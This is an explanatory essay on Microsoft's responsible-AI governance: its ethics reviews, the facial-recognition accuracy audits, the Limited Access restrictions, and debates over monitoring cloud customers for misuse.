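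Microsoft used privacy law as its historical model for AI law, but the dates don't fit its argument very well. It traced the field to a 1973 report by the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, whose principles later influenced the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995. The directive came 22 years after the report, a longer delay than the one Smith and Shum had called a mistake. Narrower laws came much sooner. In 1974, for example, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which covers records held by federal agencies. The history of privacy law therefore supports agreeing on principles early, but it also shows that governments can pass limited laws while the technology is still developing.

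Their forecast about timing was right. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, about six and a half years after the foreword. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal rules, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

### Aether and the review Shum promised

Microsoft's internal ethics committee was called Aether, short for "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research". It brought together senior people from engineering, research, consulting and law to propose company policy and advise on difficult cases.

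Accounts differ on who founded Microsoft's Aether committee. In March 2018, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff by email that "Harry and Brad Smith" had established it (Nadella, 2018, *Satya Nadella email to employees*). But *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, names Smith and Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who chaired it, as co-founders in 2016, while Microsoft dates its launch to 2017. Perhaps Shum backed the committee as head of AI and research while Horvitz ran it. There is good evidence that Shum supported Aether, but little that he designed its work.

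Aether's most practical contribution was a review of "sensitive uses". In 2017 one of its working groups proposed three criteria for sending a project to a special committee before deployment. A project would qualify if its use or misuse was reasonably likely to cause serious physical or psychological injury, damage someone's legal position or chances in life, or restrict human rights. A model that decides who gets credit would meet the second criterion. According to Horvitz's website, Microsoft declined some customer deals and limited others after these reviews. By 2019, when Shum promised a regular check for new products, Microsoft already had an ethics review for selected cases.

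In the fall of 2019, while Shum was still at the company, Microsoft introduced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022). The Standard turns Microsoft's six AI principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft also set up an Office of Responsible AI that year, which took over the sensitive-use reviews from Aether.

In March 2020 academic researchers reported that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft investigated and concluded that its own testing before release had fallen short. The Standard was only a few months old, so this finding is better evidence about the testing that came before it. A provider's review matters because a fault in a rented speech service affects every app built on it, and a small developer with 20 test recordings would probably never find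 it.

The review is now much larger. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and an automated system sends them the requirements that apply. The team then identifies, measures and tries to reduce the risks, and reviewers check the results before release. From July 2025 to June 2026 Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in this way, along with more than 450 sensitive-use reviews. The sensitive-use team has processed over 1,900 cases since 2019, about a quarter of them in those 12 months. These totals don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product.

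One case from the 2026 report comes close to the shipping tests Shum had wanted. A Microsoft team tested MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, without filters and found that it could produce some harmful images. The team added filters for the requests and the pictures, then tested again with prompts designed to get around them. It also noticed that an innocent request, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", could produce unrequested pictures of children. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Microsoft used the same basic protections for the next version of the model, which outside developers can build into their own apps.

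### Customers the review does not reach

A review before release examines what Microsoft is about to sell. Reviewers can try thousands of prompts on an image model, but they can't inspect every app that developers will make with it. With the loan model, Microsoft might see applicants' data and scores, but it would not see the officer rejecting everyone who scored 70%.

The review sometimes covers a particular customer's plans. Nearly 30% of the sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026, or about 130, were systems that Microsoft staff were building for specific customers. In a training example from Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an employee referred a proposal to use facial recognition on drivers and prisoners, which led to an investigation of the proposal's likely effects on people and society.

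These cases reach the reviewers because someone at Microsoft knows what the customer intends. A developer who signs up online may never speak to anyone at the company. Reviewers are therefore most likely to miss uses by the independent developers and small firms that Shum most wanted to reach, and they tend to miss more as a service becomes easier to obtain.

Microsoft relies mainly on contracts and advice for these customers. The advice was vague in the early days of *The Future Computed*. *Our shared responsibility for AI*, a Microsoft post for companies that build on its products, called them "ideally suited to help us ask the right questions". The duties are now more specific. Microsoft says customers must follow a code of conduct "in good faith". It also divides the work of using AI safely according to the type of service, so a customer who buys a finished application has less to do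 than one who runs its own model on rented machines. Microsoft also issued 20 documents between January 2026 and the report's publication that September, explaining what particular products can do, where they fail and what customers should do about it.

Microsoft now accepts in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that checks before release are not enough and that organizations also need to watch their systems in use and intervene when necessary. One of its tools for this, ASSERT, turns a developer's written rules for an AI system into tests the developer can repeat after launch. This is close to Shum's original idea, since it gives a small team a testing method it might not have been able to build. But using ASSERT is voluntary, and a developer who wants to do harm has no reason to use it.

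## How critics weighed wide access against misuse

A service open to any developer is also open to people who want to do harm. Critics focused on Microsoft's services or the industry's loose use of the word "democratize", and few, if any, directed this objection at Shum by name. Shum came close to making the point himself in March 2019, when he said the industry had failed to foresee both flaws in its technology and some of the troubling ways people used it, according to MIT Technology Review. Facial recognition had both problems. It was bad at identifying people with dark skin, and China had paired it with surveillance cameras to monitor Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

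### Cheaper attacks and central access

A month after Microsoft released *The Future Computed*, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and other organizations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They argued that AI can reduce the skilled human labour needed for attacks, so that more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. One example was spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to its victim. Criminals have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones, but software that does the tailoring lets them send many convincing ones.

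Smith and Shum's case for access rests on the same premise as the concern about misuse. If ready-made parts let a clinic build something it couldn't build before, they do the same for a stalker. Most customers are harmless, but one abuser can hurt thousands of people.

Brundage and colleagues suggested several remedies for further study, including "central access licensing", in which users send requests to a model on the provider's machines and never receive the underlying code. Companies were already doing this for image recognition and sentiment analysis, so Cognitive Services fitted the description well. The provider can forbid harmful uses in its terms, sue people who break them, limit how fast anyone sends requests, and cancel a customer's key. The arrangement that left small developers dependent on Microsoft therefore also let it cut off abusers, which nobody can do to someone who has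 downloaded the Cognitive Toolkit.

Central access can also make large attacks unprofitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one scam message in 100,000 earns $500, or half a cent per message on average. If a provider charges a tenth of a cent per message, the scam makes money. At one cent it loses money, while an office that writes 50 ordinary messages a day pays only 50 cents. But the higher price wouldn't deter a criminal who hopes to steal $50,000 from a single company.

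Brundage and colleagues also noted that central access keeps the technology away from well-meaning researchers as well as criminals, and that an attacker may be able to reconstruct a model by studying its answers. They added that it concentrates AI in a few organizations, whose own staff could abuse it. Some people at the workshop behind the report thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI. The report left open how well a provider can detect malicious use.

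*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) points out that model licences work only if abusers respect them or someone can take legal action. Abusers may be hard to identify or live in countries that don't enforce the licence, and the maker of a model may not have the money to pursue them. A cloud provider is better placed than someone who publishes a model under a licence, because once it finds an abuser it can stop the service without going to court.

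### Facial recognition that failed some people more than others

The best-known criticism of Microsoft's face service concerned its errors. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well three commercial services guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. They tested Microsoft's Face API, which was part of Cognitive Services, and services from IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Gebru was working at Microsoft Research at the time of publication.

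Existing collections of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, 86% in one case, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. They tested the services in April and May 2017, around the time of that year's Build conference.

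| Group | Share of photos | Microsoft's error rate | Errors, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 56 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 19 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0 |

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, but darker-skinned women accounted for about 70% of the errors, as calculated from the published percentages. Microsoft still did better on this group than its rivals, which misclassified about 35% of them.

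Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Because all the portraits in the study showed people facing the camera in decent light, the researchers expected more errors on everyday pictures.

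A developer could do little about these errors. Unlike Custom Vision, Microsoft's face service returned only "male" or "female", without a probability. The service's documentation gave no accuracy figures on standard tests for this task. Someone building an app in 2017 would have had to collect and label hundreds of faces to discover the problem.

The study measured guesses about gender, so it can't show how often the service mistook one person for another, the error that could lead police to the wrong suspect.

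In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had cut its facial recognition error rates by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for all women. ID Tech Wire noted that the company did not disclose what differences remained. Shum later said Microsoft had expanded its databases with photos altered to show a wider variety of skin colours, eyebrows and lighting.

An independent check supports most of this. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and found that the gap in error rates between Microsoft's best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to about 1.5. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women.

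According to Communications of the ACM, the second audit does not prove that the first one caused the improvements. The first audit is still the most likely explanation, since the companies it named improved within months while companies it hadn't named still had large gaps. But *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that Microsoft's and Amazon's services were both still least accurate for African-American women in tests on another set of photos.

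Wide access helped to expose the fault, because independent researchers could send photos to the same service as any developer. Microsoft also ran the service centrally, so it could retrain one model and offer the new version to every customer, which helped to correct the fault.

### Immigration enforcement and the call for a law

Better accuracy does not prevent harmful use and can make it more effective. For example, a system that recognizes everyone equally well is better at tracking people who attend a protest.

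In January 2018 a Microsoft marketing post about a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) included a sentence on how the agency might use facial recognition. The post attracted wide attention that June, when the government was separating migrant children from their families at the southern border. Smith replied in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) that the contract covered email, calendars, messaging and documents, that ICE was not using facial recognition under it, and that Microsoft had not worked on anything connected with the separations.

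Smith's facts rebut the charge that Microsoft was supplying ICE with facial recognition, but some critics wanted the company to end all work with the agency. He replied that an agency doing something wrong today may do something admirable later, so society needs legal principles that outlast any one administration.

Smith asked Congress to set up a bipartisan commission of experts on facial recognition. He thought it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than the other way around. He also argued that one company's refusal to sell the technology would achieve little if its competitors kept selling it. In the meantime, he said, Microsoft was moving more slowly and had turned down some customers because of the risk to human rights.

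He admitted that Microsoft could control a complete service, or the work of its own consultants, fairly tightly, but had much less control over outsiders who built their own systems from its infrastructure and off-the-shelf parts. Shum was encouraging every developer to build systems this way.

By December 2018, Smith wanted facial recognition laws to start passing in 2019. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, he warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" and proposed that sellers be required to explain the limits of their systems and let independent testers examine them. A qualified person would review results before any decision with serious consequences for someone. Police would need a court order to use facial recognition to follow a particular person through public places, except in an emergency.

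Smith's proposal on consent was much weaker. Shops would put up a clear notice, and anyone who walked in would count as having agreed. But a person who needs the only pharmacy in town can't really refuse. Smith acknowledged that consumer groups might want more and that European law already required more.

The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, called for "stringent regulation" of facial recognition the same month. Smith and his critics therefore agreed that the technology needed laws, but their agreement did not settle what companies should sell before those laws passed. Google had announced that it would not offer general-purpose facial recognition for the time being, so competition did not force companies to sell it.

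On June 11, 2020, Microsoft announced that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. Its documentation still included this ban in June 2026.

### What Microsoft withdrew in 2022

On June 21, 2022, Microsoft applied its Limited Access policy to facial recognition. The policy requires customers to get approval before using certain sensitive services. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains the change, and a separate Microsoft notice lists the restricted features.

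| Function | Rule from June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Finding a face in a picture, or checking blur and head angle | Open to any customer |
| Verify: checking whether two photos show the same person | Approval needed |
| Identify: searching for a face among a group of known people | Approval needed |
| Recognizing celebrities | Approval needed |
| Inferring emotion, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair or makeup | Withdrawn from general use |

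New customers had to apply at once. Existing customers had until June 30, 2023, to get approval for recognition or stop using the withdrawn functions. Microsoft kept those functions in a few of its own products for people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes a blind user's surroundings.

Microsoft gave both scientific and ethical reasons for its decision on emotion recognition. Experts disagree on what an emotion is, and the same facial expression can reflect different feelings in different cultures and settings. An employer who used the service to reject gloomy job applicants might have rejected people who only looked gloomy.

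The withdrawal also ended general access to the gender-guessing function that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. By then Microsoft had closed most of the accuracy gap on their portraits. It withdrew the function largely because customers could use the guesses to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services, a risk that better accuracy would not remove.

The rules have since become stricter. According to documentation from March 2026, Microsoft offers the Face service only to "managed customers and partners", meaning broadly those who deal directly with its staff. They must apply and choose an approved use when they register, and Microsoft may later ask them to confirm it. The current list of restricted features is narrower than that wording suggests, since it names Identify, Verify and the ID the service assigns to a face. Microsoft also applies Limited Access to speaker recognition, custom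 synthetic voices and changes to the safety filters on OpenAI's models in Azure.

This reverses Shum's offer for one group of services. In 2017 a developer could get a key for face recognition by signing up online. Today a company the size of Uber can probably still get one, but an independent programmer in Nairobi with no contact at Microsoft probably can't. Microsoft still offers most of its other AI services to any developer with an account, and restricts only the functions it considers most dangerous.

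Restricting access also makes independent safety testing harder. Smith had asked for laws that would let independent groups test facial recognition over the internet, as Buolamwini and Gebru had done. Researchers now need Microsoft's approval to repeat such a test on its recognition service. Microsoft gives customers tools to compare errors between groups of people using their own photos, but customers have less reason than independent researchers to publish bad results.

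### Watching for misuse without reading customers' data

Approval depends on what a customer says at the start. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, looked at what a provider could learn after approval. They worked at the University of Cambridge and received some of their funding from Microsoft.

Some critics proposed that cloud providers look for patterns of use that suggest misuse. A customer who sends face recognition requests at a very high rate, or keeps submitting pictures with many different faces, may be watching a whole population. Repeated searches for one face in pictures from many places suggest that someone is tracking that person. A customer who looks for both placards and faces in the same pictures may be screening protesters. The provider could also compare customers with one another, or with their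 own past behaviour, to catch unforeseen misuse.

Javadi and colleagues stressed that such patterns justify only a closer look. A company that stores family photos would also submit millions of different faces. Even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent customers if abusers were rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, 100 of them abusers, and its system catches 90% of the abusers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 abusers and 999 innocent customers, so only about one flag in 12 would be right. The provider needs people to investigate the flags, and it can't fairly cut off every customer the system flags.

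Some of the evidence is easy to collect, because providers charge by the request and so already count requests. Microsoft also limited how fast customers could call its face service, and Amazon's service detected no more than 100 faces in one image. A provider can spot a sudden jump in use from request counts, but it may have to examine the pictures to tell whether they come from a photo album or a police camera.

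European privacy law makes it difficult for a provider to check customers' pictures for misuse. The provider takes on legal responsibility for that analysis. Some of the data will be especially sensitive, and Javadi and colleagues thought the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people shown to analyse it. But the provider would have to process the pictures to find out whom to ask.

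European liability rules at the time also gave providers a reason not to monitor their customers. The rules protected companies that passively stored other people's material without knowing it was illegal. AI services may have been too active to qualify. If they did qualify, monitoring could give a provider knowledge that obliged it to act, so it might prefer to "play dumb". Javadi and colleagues suggested that a law requiring monitoring, with proper safeguards, could also give providers the legal basis they lacked for doing it. This would solve the legal problem, but a hospital or law firm could still object to Microsoft examining its files.

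### Two cases from 2025

In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure AI services, produce content that its rules forbid and sell access to others. Microsoft revoked the group's access, and the next month it named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Approving customers in advance offers little protection against this kind of abuse, because the stolen credentials belonged to real customers. Monitoring is more promising, since a thief is likely to use an account differently from its owner. Microsoft could also shut the intruders out, which it could not have done if they had been running a downloaded model. But the defendants' locations show how hard it is to enforce terms of use across borders.

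The other case involved a customer using its own account. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians on Azure. On September 25 Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. He said the company had reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's content.

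Microsoft could therefore find enough evidence to act without reading the customer's files, which suggests that monitoring conflicts with privacy less than it seems to. But it found that evidence after journalists had told it where to look. Limited Access would have helped little, because it restricts particular AI functions and the unit had also used ordinary storage. Microsoft could end its own part in the surveillance, but the unit could still move its recordings to another company or its own machines. Smith had made much the same point in 2018, when he argued that one seller's refusal would achieve little without a law that bound all sellers.
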